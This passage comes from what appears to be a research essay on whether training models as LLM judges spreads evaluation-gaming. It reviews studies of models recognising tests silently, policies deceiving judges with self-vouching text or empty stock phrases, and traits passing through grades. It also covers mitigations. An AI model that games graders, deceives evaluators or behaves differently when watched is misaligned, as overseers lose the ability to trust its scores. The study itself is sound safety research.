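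The model's activations changed too. Anthropic compared features in an early copy of the model with those in the final one. Features are directions in the activations, which Anthropic labels by the text they respond to. On the honeypots that resembled training data, the feature that grew most was one for fake or suspicious content. On ordinary documents like those in pretraining, the features hardly changed. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of this training, and that the recognition then became more salient. This fits the UK institute's finding that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often than its predecessors but was no better at identifying them.

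For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that it suspected of encouraging reasoning about tests. The model trained instead on requests from users who had a convenient but unethical way out of a problem, and never on anything resembling a honeypot. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose as training continued. It ended about as high as Sonnet 4.5's, though below Claude Haiku 4.5's.

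Anthropic suspects that this was partly because it had trained Opus 4.5 to think more carefully about the motivation behind a prompt, which could be to test the model. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a post written on the day of the release, instead attributes the remarks to a wider habit of reasoning about reward. On this view, a model that recognises an alignment test is better able to choose how to act, so RL reinforces the recognition, and more realistic training scenarios wouldn't help. The post also notes that Anthropic may have removed more than honeypots, which makes it harder to tell what removing them achieved.

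Filtering also failed to prevent test awareness in a smaller experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, explains in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the researchers removed every example that mentioned a test from the data used to train a model to reason about its safety rules. The model still mentioned tests more often over the short RL run that followed. Hobbhahn concludes that this will happen by default to anyone who trains modern models with RL. Two companies are a small sample for such a broad claim, but in June 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations could largely be used to tell tests from real use.

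Leaving test transcripts out of a judge's training data might therefore help less than hoped. Anthropic's explanation also gives more reason to worry about judges than the honeypots do. Judges of safety behaviour have to work out the purpose of a prompt, and a judge that reasons before its verdict would practise this constantly. If the habit carried over to answering prompts itself, the judge might start to consider whether it was being tested, even if it had never graded a test.

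### How awareness changes from stage to stage

The Allen Institute for AI has released copies of its Olmo 3 models from every stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could repeat their measurements on them. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 found at least a weak sign of awareness in the outputs.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
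| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probes could already separate tests from real conversations in the pretrained models, and they did so better after SFT, with little change in later stages. The direction they found shifted between the pretrained model and SFT, then barely moved. Its cosine similarity (where 1 means identical) was at least 0.998 between any two later stages, but between those stages and the pretrained model it was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. So whatever the models represented about tests was mostly in place after SFT, although the larger model went on to mention tests more.

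The training data helps explain why SFT has this effect. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) looked at 6,735 safety-related prompts. DeepSeek-R1 had written the target responses in the SFT data, and 21% of them mentioned the possibility of a test. Olmo learned the habit at least partly by imitation. When the researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter model 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, it mentioned tests in about 1.2% of its reasoning at the end of pretraining and much more often after SFT. Preference training then sharply reduced the rate, and RL raised it again by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

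The fall after preference training is puzzling. Heidari and colleagues saw no fall as sharp with their prompts, and 8% of the preferred responses in the preference data mentioned a test, against 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is still lower than the 21% in the SFT data. A commenter on their post objects that preference training depends on the difference between preferred and rejected responses, which should have pushed the rate up. The objection seems right, so something else about the preferred responses was probably responsible.

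The 21% matters for judges trained on a stronger judge's reasoning. If that reasoning often includes remarks that a prompt looks like a safety test, SFT teaches the new judge to make them too. This doesn't apply to judges trained only on scores, which contain no such remarks.

### A model that recognises tests without saying so

Such a judge could still recognise tests silently, and Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could detect this. Their model organism leaves a visible sign whenever it thinks it is in a test, but doesn't mention the test in its reasoning.

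The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose X100 models add the symbol § to their answers when they believe someone is evaluating them. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B used the symbol but also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers then collected benchmark runs in which the symbol appeared and real conversations in which it didn't. They had another model remove mentions of tests and symbols from the reasoning, and used supervised fine-tuning and preference training to make Qwen3.5-27B reason like the edited versions.

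The table shows how often the organism used the symbol when its system prompt identified it as an X100 model, and when the prompt also said that this was or was not an evaluation.

| Prompts | Nothing said | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

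The symbol clearly depends on what the organism believes about evaluation, since a single statement can make it appear or disappear. Without such a statement, though, the organism mainly recognises exams. Its use of the symbol correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not with remarks that somebody was probing that model's intentions (−0.09). The organism mostly missed safety tests, where awareness would do the most damage.

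In tests where the model acts as an agent with tools, it rarely used the symbol even after being told in the prompt that it was being evaluated (6.3% of the time in one test and 0.4% in another). The model had the information but usually failed to act on it, which the researchers attribute to the format being very different from anything in the training data. A judge that learned to treat tests specially while grading short answers might similarly fail to do so when working as an agent.

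The training reduced the share of HarmBench responses that mentioned an evaluator's intentions from 14% to 0.5%. It only about halved the share of MMLU responses with remarks about test questions, from 34.5% to 17%.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the organism's activations. They tested ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and "activation oracles", which are models tuned to answer questions about activations. The best version of each had a median AUC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively, across four data sets. On one data set, all of them performed close to chance. This was supposed to be an easy case, because the organism relies on conspicuous cues and is about to output its verdict as a symbol. A judge that outputs no such symbol would probably be harder to detect.

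### Whether recognising a test changes the answer

Evaluation awareness would matter less if models didn't act on it, and stated awareness often seems to have little effect on their answers. In one set of experiments, researchers ran eight open-weight reasoning models ten times on each prompt from four benchmarks, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. On the same prompt, answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on safety, between runs that mentioned a test and runs that didn't.

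Inserting a remark about a test a third of the way through the reasoning changed almost nothing. Inserting it at the start had more effect, and made political answers noncommittal 11.3 percentage points more often. The researchers attribute this to models settling on an answer early and mentioning the test afterwards. However, these models already rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so awareness had little room to improve their behaviour.

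Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it remarked in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it remarked that the user was testing its boundaries. A judge that grades helpfulness and a judge that grades safety could presumably form different ideas of what behaviour a test rewards.

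Effects have been larger in models under more temptation. Hobbhahn reports that a model took covert actions more often when Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about tests from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to tests and saw more misaligned behaviour, mostly a greater willingness to go along with harmful requests, though the model was still no worse than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. The same kind of intervention had only slight effects on Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic, and suppressing random features in the automated audits had similar but weaker effects.

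People can easily overestimate how much this changes a benchmark score. Bharadwaj and Kirk followed up work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK institute, in which 3 to 6% of runs mentioned a test. Those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 percentage points. Some of that increase would come from the prompts themselves, since models tend to refuse the prompts that look most like tests. The calculation leaves out runs in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how common those are.

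### How much of this applies to a judge

No published experiment appears to have measured evaluation awareness in the same model before and after training it as a judge. Judge training probably adds little to a model's general ability to recognise tests, because pretrained models already have much of that ability. It could make the model familiar with one developer's unpublished tests. Sonnet 4.5's internal reaction to honeypots like those in its training supports this, although Sonnet 4.5 had acted in such scenarios, whereas a judge only reads them.

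Judge training seems more likely to affect how readily a model thinks of tests, and the size of the effect should depend heavily on the recipe. A judge trained by SFT to output bare scores gets almost no practice at this, while one trained with RL to reason about what a prompt is trying to achieve gets a lot. If the same weights also produce answers, as in DeepSeek's specialists, the habit could easily carry over to those answers. Even then, the effect of judge training could be hard to isolate. Ordinary RL raised o3's stated evaluation awareness tenfold without training it to grade, so a former judge that often mentions tests might have picked up the habit in the rest of its training.

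Finding few remarks about tests would be just as hard to interpret. A model that had learned to give short verdicts as a judge might also give short answers, and then its developer would find few such remarks whether or not the model recognised tests.

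## How a judge's knowledge could reach other models

When a judge only grades, its knowledge of evaluators can inflate scores only if that knowledge reaches another model. Premise 4 is that this transfer happens. The three main ways to build one model from another differ a lot in what they can pass on.

Suppose a company has trained a judge on its private rubric for customer-service replies, and now wants a model that writes such replies.

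- Inherited weights. The company goes on training the judge itself, or averages the judge's weights with those of another model. The new model starts with some or all of what the judge had stored.
- Imitation. The company trains another model on the judge's critiques, its reasoning or its own answers. A critique can state a criterion outright, so the student can learn it by reading.
- Reward. The company trains a policy on the judge's grades. The policy sees nothing the judge wrote and gets only a number for each of its own answers.

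A grade from 0 to 9 holds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but a million grades could hold as much information as the text of a short novel. The tighter limit is that each grade concerns only what the policy wrote. If the rubric penalises promising a refund by a certain date, a policy that never makes such a promise learns nothing about that rule. Nor does a grade for a reply about refunds reveal when the company's monitors run or what its tests look like. A policy can therefore learn the judge's criteria fairly well from grades, but hardly anything about the oversight process.

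Knowledge of exploits is a special case because reward mostly does not pass it on. When a judge recognises a trick, it gives a low grade, and training moves the policy away from the trick. The policy is rewarded only for tricks the judge misses, so those are mostly the ones it learns. A critique that describes a trick, however, does pass on the judge's knowledge of it.

### Policies that fooled the reference judge

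The most informative experiment on reward is by Liu and colleagues, who trained small Qwen3 judges to match the scores of a much larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers used these judges to train policies from three starting models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Then gpt-oss-120b, which had not graded any of the policies during training, scored their answers to 1,000 new instructions.

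Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason ended up with perfect scores from their own judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

The policies trained by reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b. These scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. But when the researchers read roughly 100 outputs from one of these policies, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found it had stopped doing what users asked. It wrote text aimed at the judge, misrepresenting the task and vouching for its own response. Even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target this pattern, gpt-oss-120b didn't catch it.

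The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 judged by comparing two answers. It won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above Gemini 2.5, but it scored only 39% on the harder general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts, again by deceiving the judge. So both policies had learned something that also worked on a judge they hadn't trained against, and the first policy hadn't trained on comparisons either.

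### What the reference judge's reasoning added

The reasoning judges trained first on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then by RL on its scores. To test whether the first stage mattered, Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges by RL alone. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies at the end of training.

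| Judge | What it trained on | Agreement | Final rating of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores, with a rubric in the prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores, by RL alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores, by RL alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Reference reasoning, then RL | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Reference reasoning, then RL | 89.3 | High |

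Agreement with gpt-oss-120b doesn't explain the difference. The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with it almost equally often, and the judge that agreed with it most often produced policies that it rated poorly. Reasoning alone wasn't enough either, since an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring also improved its policies very little by gpt-oss-120b's ratings. The length of the reasoning did matter. Judges trained on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b generally produced policies that it rated lower.

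One explanation is that a judge that has copied the reference judge's reasoning also makes its mistakes, so a policy that learns to fool the copy can also fool the original. On this account, the small judge picked up something about gpt-oss-120b by imitating it, and the policy then picked it up through the small judge's rewards. Training small judges on bare scores passed on much less of it, even though they learned to predict the scores well.

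The other explanation is that the reference reasoning made the small judges harder to fool. Simple tricks would have stopped working, and training would have continued until the policies found something that fools strong judges in general. The policies' success against GPT-4.1 somewhat favours this explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and wouldn't have been fooled by a trick that exploits a weakness peculiar to gpt-oss-120b. But OpenAI made both models, so they may share weaknesses that other strong judges don't have.

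Even the first explanation is not enough to support premise 4 as a claim about knowledge. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss-120b or the small judges knew about the weakness, only that they failed to notice when a policy exploited it. But premise 4 also covers gaming, and there the result is more worrying, because training on one judge's grades produced policies that gamed two other judges, including the one whose standard the training judge was supposed to represent.

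### Exploits that no judge had to teach

A policy may simply stumble on an exploit. Suppose one answer in 100,000 happens to contain a trick that the judge rewards. Over a million graded answers, the chance that the trick never appears is

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.005%

Once it has appeared and earned a high grade, training makes it more common. A policy that had inherited some knowledge of the trick, and tried it in one answer in 1,000, would get there sooner but probably end up in the same place. Liu and colleagues' policies had received at least 700,000 grades by the time their scores from gpt-oss-120b took off, so there was plenty of room for chance. (Their strategy had several parts, which the policies presumably found bit by bit.)

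*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports the same thing with evaluators that had no judge training. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, solved grade-school mathematics problems. Its reward was log p, where p is the probability that the evaluator answers "Yes" when asked whether the solution is correct. When the evaluator used the policy's own current weights, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with an answer key. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions became formulaic and full of empty assurances that the answer was right.

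Accuracy also began to fall late in training with two frozen evaluators from other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so the decline doesn't seem to depend on any inside knowledge the policy had from sharing its evaluator's weights. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse either, because the policy found patterns that most of them accepted. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies training with panels of judges, similarly warns that policies inherit their judges' biases and that a panel doesn't remove the biases its members share.

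Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. Such a small share was probably enough partly because the reward is logarithmic. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 gains the policy about 0.1, but if the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong and p drops to 0.001, the policy loses 6.8, about 70 times as much. A trick that fails on one problem in a hundred therefore gains the policy little on average.

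Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an even simpler exploit by accident while training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that normally introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept marking them correct, even though it had a reference answer for every problem. Several other leading models made the same mistake when the researchers tested them, and larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones.

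Zhao and colleagues then trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. These judges almost never accepted the empty responses, including phrases that weren't in the training data, and they agreed with human graders about as well as before. They had learned more about this exploit than ordinary judges do, so a policy trained on their grades should be less likely to use it. But if a developer reused one of these judges' weights for a policy, what the judge had learned might instead help the policy find the exploit.

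Search explains gaming well during RL, when a policy gets feedback on everything it tries. It works less well as an explanation when a model takes a benchmark once without seeing its grades, because the model must have learned the trick beforehand. Inherited knowledge would matter most on such benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' policies did use a trick they already had on Arena-Hard, but they had found it in their own training.

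### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

If policies gained a judge's knowledge through its grades, judges with better knowledge of the standard should train better policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, some by SFT to give only a verdict and others by RL to reason first. They then used both kinds to train policies.

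At every size, the reasoning judges predicted the reference judge's verdicts on human-written stories more accurately than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference judge gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained by the verdict-only judge. Accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality even within one judge's training run, where a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

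This result may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that judges that reasoned did better, although the two seem opposed. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had no reference reasoning to learn from, because their reference judge gives verdicts without any. They resemble the judges that Liu and colleagues trained by RL alone, whose policies also did poorly. In both experiments, the best-rated policies came from the judges that worked most like the reference judge, perhaps because those judges shared its blind spots.

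Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility but say they can't settle it with their data. Some signs suggest that the ratings overstate the quality of the stories. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a policy trained by a verdict-only judge had the same opening line when the policy was at its peak. When a different judge compared outputs from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Judge size helped more consistently than judge accuracy. Larger judges usually trained better-rated policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

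### Preferences that pass through meaningless text

So far, the policies have learned from what their judges reward in ordinary answers. A judge might also pass on traits unrelated to those answers. This possibility comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from text that doesn't mention it.

In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and train a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student outputs "cat" more often than before. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

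Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, replaced the teacher with a judge. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed to love an animal. Each list was scored by how probable it was under the judge's instructions relative to a neutral copy, and the highest-scoring list was labelled preferred and the lowest rejected. Preference training on these pairs moved the student towards the judge's animal. Swapping the labels moved it away, so the labels must have carried the preference. The results varied a lot between animals.

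Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to RL with a single score for each output. Their students, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The reward was how probable the judge found each list. To a first approximation, one step of training changes the student's preference for an animal by

ΔB ≈ η Σ Aᵢkᵢ

where η is the learning rate, Aᵢ is how far the judge's score for list i lies above the average for its group, and kᵢ is how much more probable list i becomes as the student's preference for the animal grows. Judges that loved an animal tended to favour invented words that shared letters with its name. If the student also writes more of these words as its own liking for the animal grows, A and k tend to be high for the same lists, and the preference passes on.

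The student moved detectably towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of model, animal pair and type of text. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and there was little sign that the student's actual choice of animal changed. In two combinations, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that depended on the judge's animal, and the transfer disappeared. They also found no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model from the same family. These judges' scores showed the preference but favoured different lists, so their A didn't align with the student's k.

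Kim and Choi then tried judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of the 12 combinations showed an effect at the end of training, but in two of these the student moved away from the judge's trait. When the students were asked about themselves, their choices changed by at most about one percentage point.

These experiments don't show oversight knowledge being passed on, because the traits they test are preferences and manners. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds favourite actors and politicians to the favourite animals. For a fact such as "the grader checks only the format" to pass on, it would have to affect which number lists the judge assigns high probability, in a way that happens to match the student. A general disposition to please graders seems more likely to pass on, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal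 Learning* (2026) reports that related traits tend to pass on together. Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge can pass on that disposition.

Subliminal learning may also be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This may not hold everywhere, because earlier researchers reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models using a fine-tuning service whose method isn't public.

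### Judges that favour their relatives' students

Imitation can inflate scores in a more ordinary way. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against each other. For two teachers and their students, the researchers computed

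leakage = ½ [(w₁ − m₁) / m₁ + (w₂ − m₂) / m₂]

where w₁ is the first student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, m₁ is the average of its win rates under the two teachers, and w₂ and m₂ are the same for the second student. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, every m is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The table shows averages over two benchmarks.

| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
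|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure detects only differences between two judges, so it misses any bias they share. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could therefore be biased despite their near-zero results.

Li and colleagues attribute the favouritism to the student copying its teacher's style, format and wording, which the teacher then scores highly as a judge. The favouritism was stronger for subjective questions and when more of the training data came from the teacher. The smallest students in a comparison of model sizes showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learn little from their teachers except surface features.

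Each student wrote like its teacher, and the teacher rated that writing higher. This isn't oversight knowledge either, because the students had no information about who would grade them and their teachers hadn't trained as judges. The scores still overstated quality, which is the outcome the argument warns about, even though nothing like premises 1 to 3 was involved. A developer who found that a former judge's student scored suspiciously well would have to rule out this explanation first.

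Judge training could make the favouritism worse. In most cases, the models that St. Amand and colleagues trained to recognise their own writing began to rank it higher, and they might also give a higher rank to a student that writes like its teacher. The same problem can arise during RL. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models favour familiar model styles, and warns that a policy built on the same base model as its reward model may get inflated rewards whatever the quality of its answers.

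### What survives in inherited weights

When a developer trains a judge further to turn it into a policy, as DeepSeek did to build its proof generator, the policy starts with everything the judge had learned, so premise 4 is true at the outset. Whether it stays true depends on how much of that knowledge survives the later training. The closest evidence is Hu and colleagues' experiment with invented documents about reward hacking, in which realistic post-training removed most of the documents' effects but left some subtler ones. Knowledge might last longer than behaviour, since a model can stop acting on something without forgetting it.

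Averaging weights passes on less. If the judge and another model both started from weights W₀, and their training changed these by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the merged model has the weights

W = W₀ + λΔ₁ + (1 − λ)Δ₂

where λ is the judge's share. With λ at one half, the merged model keeps half of the change that judge training made, but that needn't amount to half of the knowledge. The merging stage in DeepSeek-V4 is closer to imitation, since it doesn't average weights.

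Even if the knowledge survives, the model may not use it. Nief and colleagues found that how much their student models showed of what they had learned depended heavily on the prompt. After training on number lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal with the training system prompt, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. Most of the effect came from the tokens of the model's name in that prompt. If judge training works similarly, much of what a judge learns could be tied to the wording of its grading instructions. A policy built from the judge's weights would then still have the knowledge but rarely use it when answering ordinary users.

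## Training choices and experiments that would separate judging skill from gaming

A developer can prevent a policy from inheriting a judge's knowledge through its weights by never initializing a policy from a judge. At least five training choices, including this one, weaken the argument by targeting different premises.

| Choice | Premise it targets |
|---|---|
| Give the judge its criteria in the prompt | 1 (judge training adds oversight knowledge) |
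| Train the judge as a separate adapter on a frozen model | 2 (the model can use the knowledge when it answers) |
| Train the judge by SFT instead of RL | 2 |
| Leave test transcripts out of the judge's data | 1, for knowledge of what tests look like |
| Never build a policy from a judge | 4 (the knowledge or the gaming passes to descendants) |

### Criteria in the prompt

If a general-purpose model can grade well from a prompt alone, the developer doesn't have to train it as a judge and so avoids adding knowledge about evaluators to its weights. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six configurations then graded all six sets of answers, a sheet of official answers,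 and a blank sheet, grading each one three times.

That produced 3,456 grades. For model-written answers, the answer explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and the choice of judge only 0.2%. More expensive models gave almost the same scores.

Lin then took guidance away from the judges on 12 of the questions. With the full rubric, agreement between judges was 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. Agreement was 0.89 when the criteria were removed but the official answer was kept. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.63 and raised scores by about 7% of full marks. Agreement stayed high on a mathematics question, presumably because the judges could work out the answer themselves.

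This is less encouraging for judges of conduct. Sixteen of the 24 questions had an official answer, and nearly all the benefit of guidance came from that answer. Nobody can supply one for whether an agent should have told its user about a mistake. On the essays, the judges' scores for the six writers differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been that similar, but Lin used no human markers, so the study shows that the judges agreed but not whether they were right.

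Weaker models may need evaluator training. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the stronger closed models matched human graders on a computer science exam with a neutral prompt. An open model matched them only after light fine-tuning on the exam's own grades. Without fine-tuning, its grading failed when instructors edited the prompt. Tuning the prompt instead can fail to generalize. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set.

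Explicit criteria make a judge's preferences easier to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward model that scores an answer on each behaviour in a rubric and combines the scores using fitted weights. The weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution that guided the preference labels discourages sycophancy. The researchers could see this and forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviour. If a judge had learned the same preference through fine-tuning, no single number would show it.

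None of this stops a policy from learning the criteria from feedback. In the system that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes, an optimiser that only rewrote prompts, and changed no model's weights, found which keywords the judge rewarded and wrapped every rationale in boilerplate full of them.

### A separate adapter

A developer can also train a judge without touching the model's original weights. With LoRA, the weights used for grading are

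W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is a frozen matrix of original weights and B and A are small trained matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W₀. Removing BA restores the original model exactly. If the developer loads the adapter only for grading, premise 2 is false by construction, because the weights that write answers have had no judge training.

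*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a design like this. The judge, which compares two answers and writes a critique, is one adapter on a frozen model. A second adapter lists the points a good critique should cover, and a third checks the judge's critiques against that list. Only the judge is needed after training. The researchers then used a 12-billion-parameter judge to train a policy that started from a different, smaller model, and the policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 15.2 to 21.4.

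They wanted a better judge and didn't test for gaming. The design shows that keeping the judge separate is practical, but it isn't evidence of safety, especially since another model graded the creative writing and the policy could have gamed that grader too. The separation is also easy to lose, because developers sometimes merge the adapter's update BA into the base weights W₀ permanently to make a model run faster. Any policy built from the merged weights would start with the judge's training.

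The main drawback of keeping the two roles separate is that the model's answers no longer benefit from its training in judging. Jiao and colleagues measured this for code. When their trained judge picked from four programs written by the original model, the success rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 when the trained model also wrote the programs. Separating the roles would therefore have lost more than half of the gain. For three other models, the loss was between 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points.

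### SFT instead of reinforcement learning

The same researchers found that SFT improved a model's rankings without improving its programs, while RL improved both. If gaming carries over the way skill does, SFT should limit its spread better than RL.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found a similar difference in another setting. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one self-prediction task using six recipes, then tested it on a wider set of tasks. It did worse than the untrained model after all three recipes that included SFT, and better after all three that used only RL. They think SFT locked the model into one form of answer. SFT may therefore limit how far training on one task affects others partly by making the model less flexible, which is a drawback if it is used for safety.

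SFT can also produce a worse judge. In Li and colleagues' experiments on EnGRICH, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9% on seven tests of judging before training, 61.4% after SFT on human critiques, and 65.9% after ordinary RL. Ordinary RL used five times as many examples as SFT, but an RL method limited to the same 12,000 examples as SFT also reached 65.9%. The gap between SFT and RL was smaller for the 12-billion-parameter model, which averaged 65.2% after SFT and 67.4% and 66.6% after the two RL methods.

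SFT also does not reliably stop what a model learns on one task from affecting others. St. Amand and colleagues trained models on authorship labels using SFT alone, and this changed how the models judged quality. Adding RL after SFT also restores some of the transfer. When Jiao and colleagues followed SFT on rankings with RL on rankings, first-try success rose to 66.9%, a gain about half as large as the one from RL alone.

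### Leaving tests out of the data

A judge can't learn what a developer's tests look like from transcripts it never trains on. The best evidence for filtering concerns harmful information rather than knowledge of tests. Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on what was left. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the measured knowledge, without otherwise degrading the model. Anthropic also notes that such information is hard to remove after training, which is a reason to filter early.

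Leaving out the transcripts that reveal the most about tests would probably harm a safety judge more than a pretrained model, because the judge most needs to practise on those transcripts. As a compromise, a developer could train judges on some tests and withhold others from every judge and policy, so that it has some tests whose details no judge has learned. A model could still suspect that it was being tested, even without knowing the particular test. When Anthropic removed honeypots from Opus 4.5's training, the remarks about tests still increased.

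### Never building a policy from a judge

Keeping the judge's weights out of every policy may be a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because a separate judge can be larger than the policy. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training and 13.6 after training with its own base model as the judge. With separate judges of 8 and 30 billion parameters, it scored 14.6 and 17.9. The main drawback for the developer is having to run a larger judge, although it also gives up designs like DeepSeek's proof generator, which was deliberately initialized from a verifier.

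This choice closes only one of the three routes from a judge to another model, because the judge's outputs and grades can still influence a policy. Kim and Choi found that preferences passed through scores only when the judge and student came from the same model, so it would be safer to take the judge from another family. Even then, a policy can find exploits by itself.

None of the five choices targets premise 3, that the model uses its knowledge to game evaluations. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* tries to address it by training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about how the models behave in deployment. In several experiments, training on documents about such cooperation closed 70 to 100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment. If this also works on judges, a developer could let a model learn a good deal about evaluation and rely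 on its disposition to cooperate. Relying on that alone would be risky, because a model that games evaluations might also appear cooperative in them.

### The missing experiment

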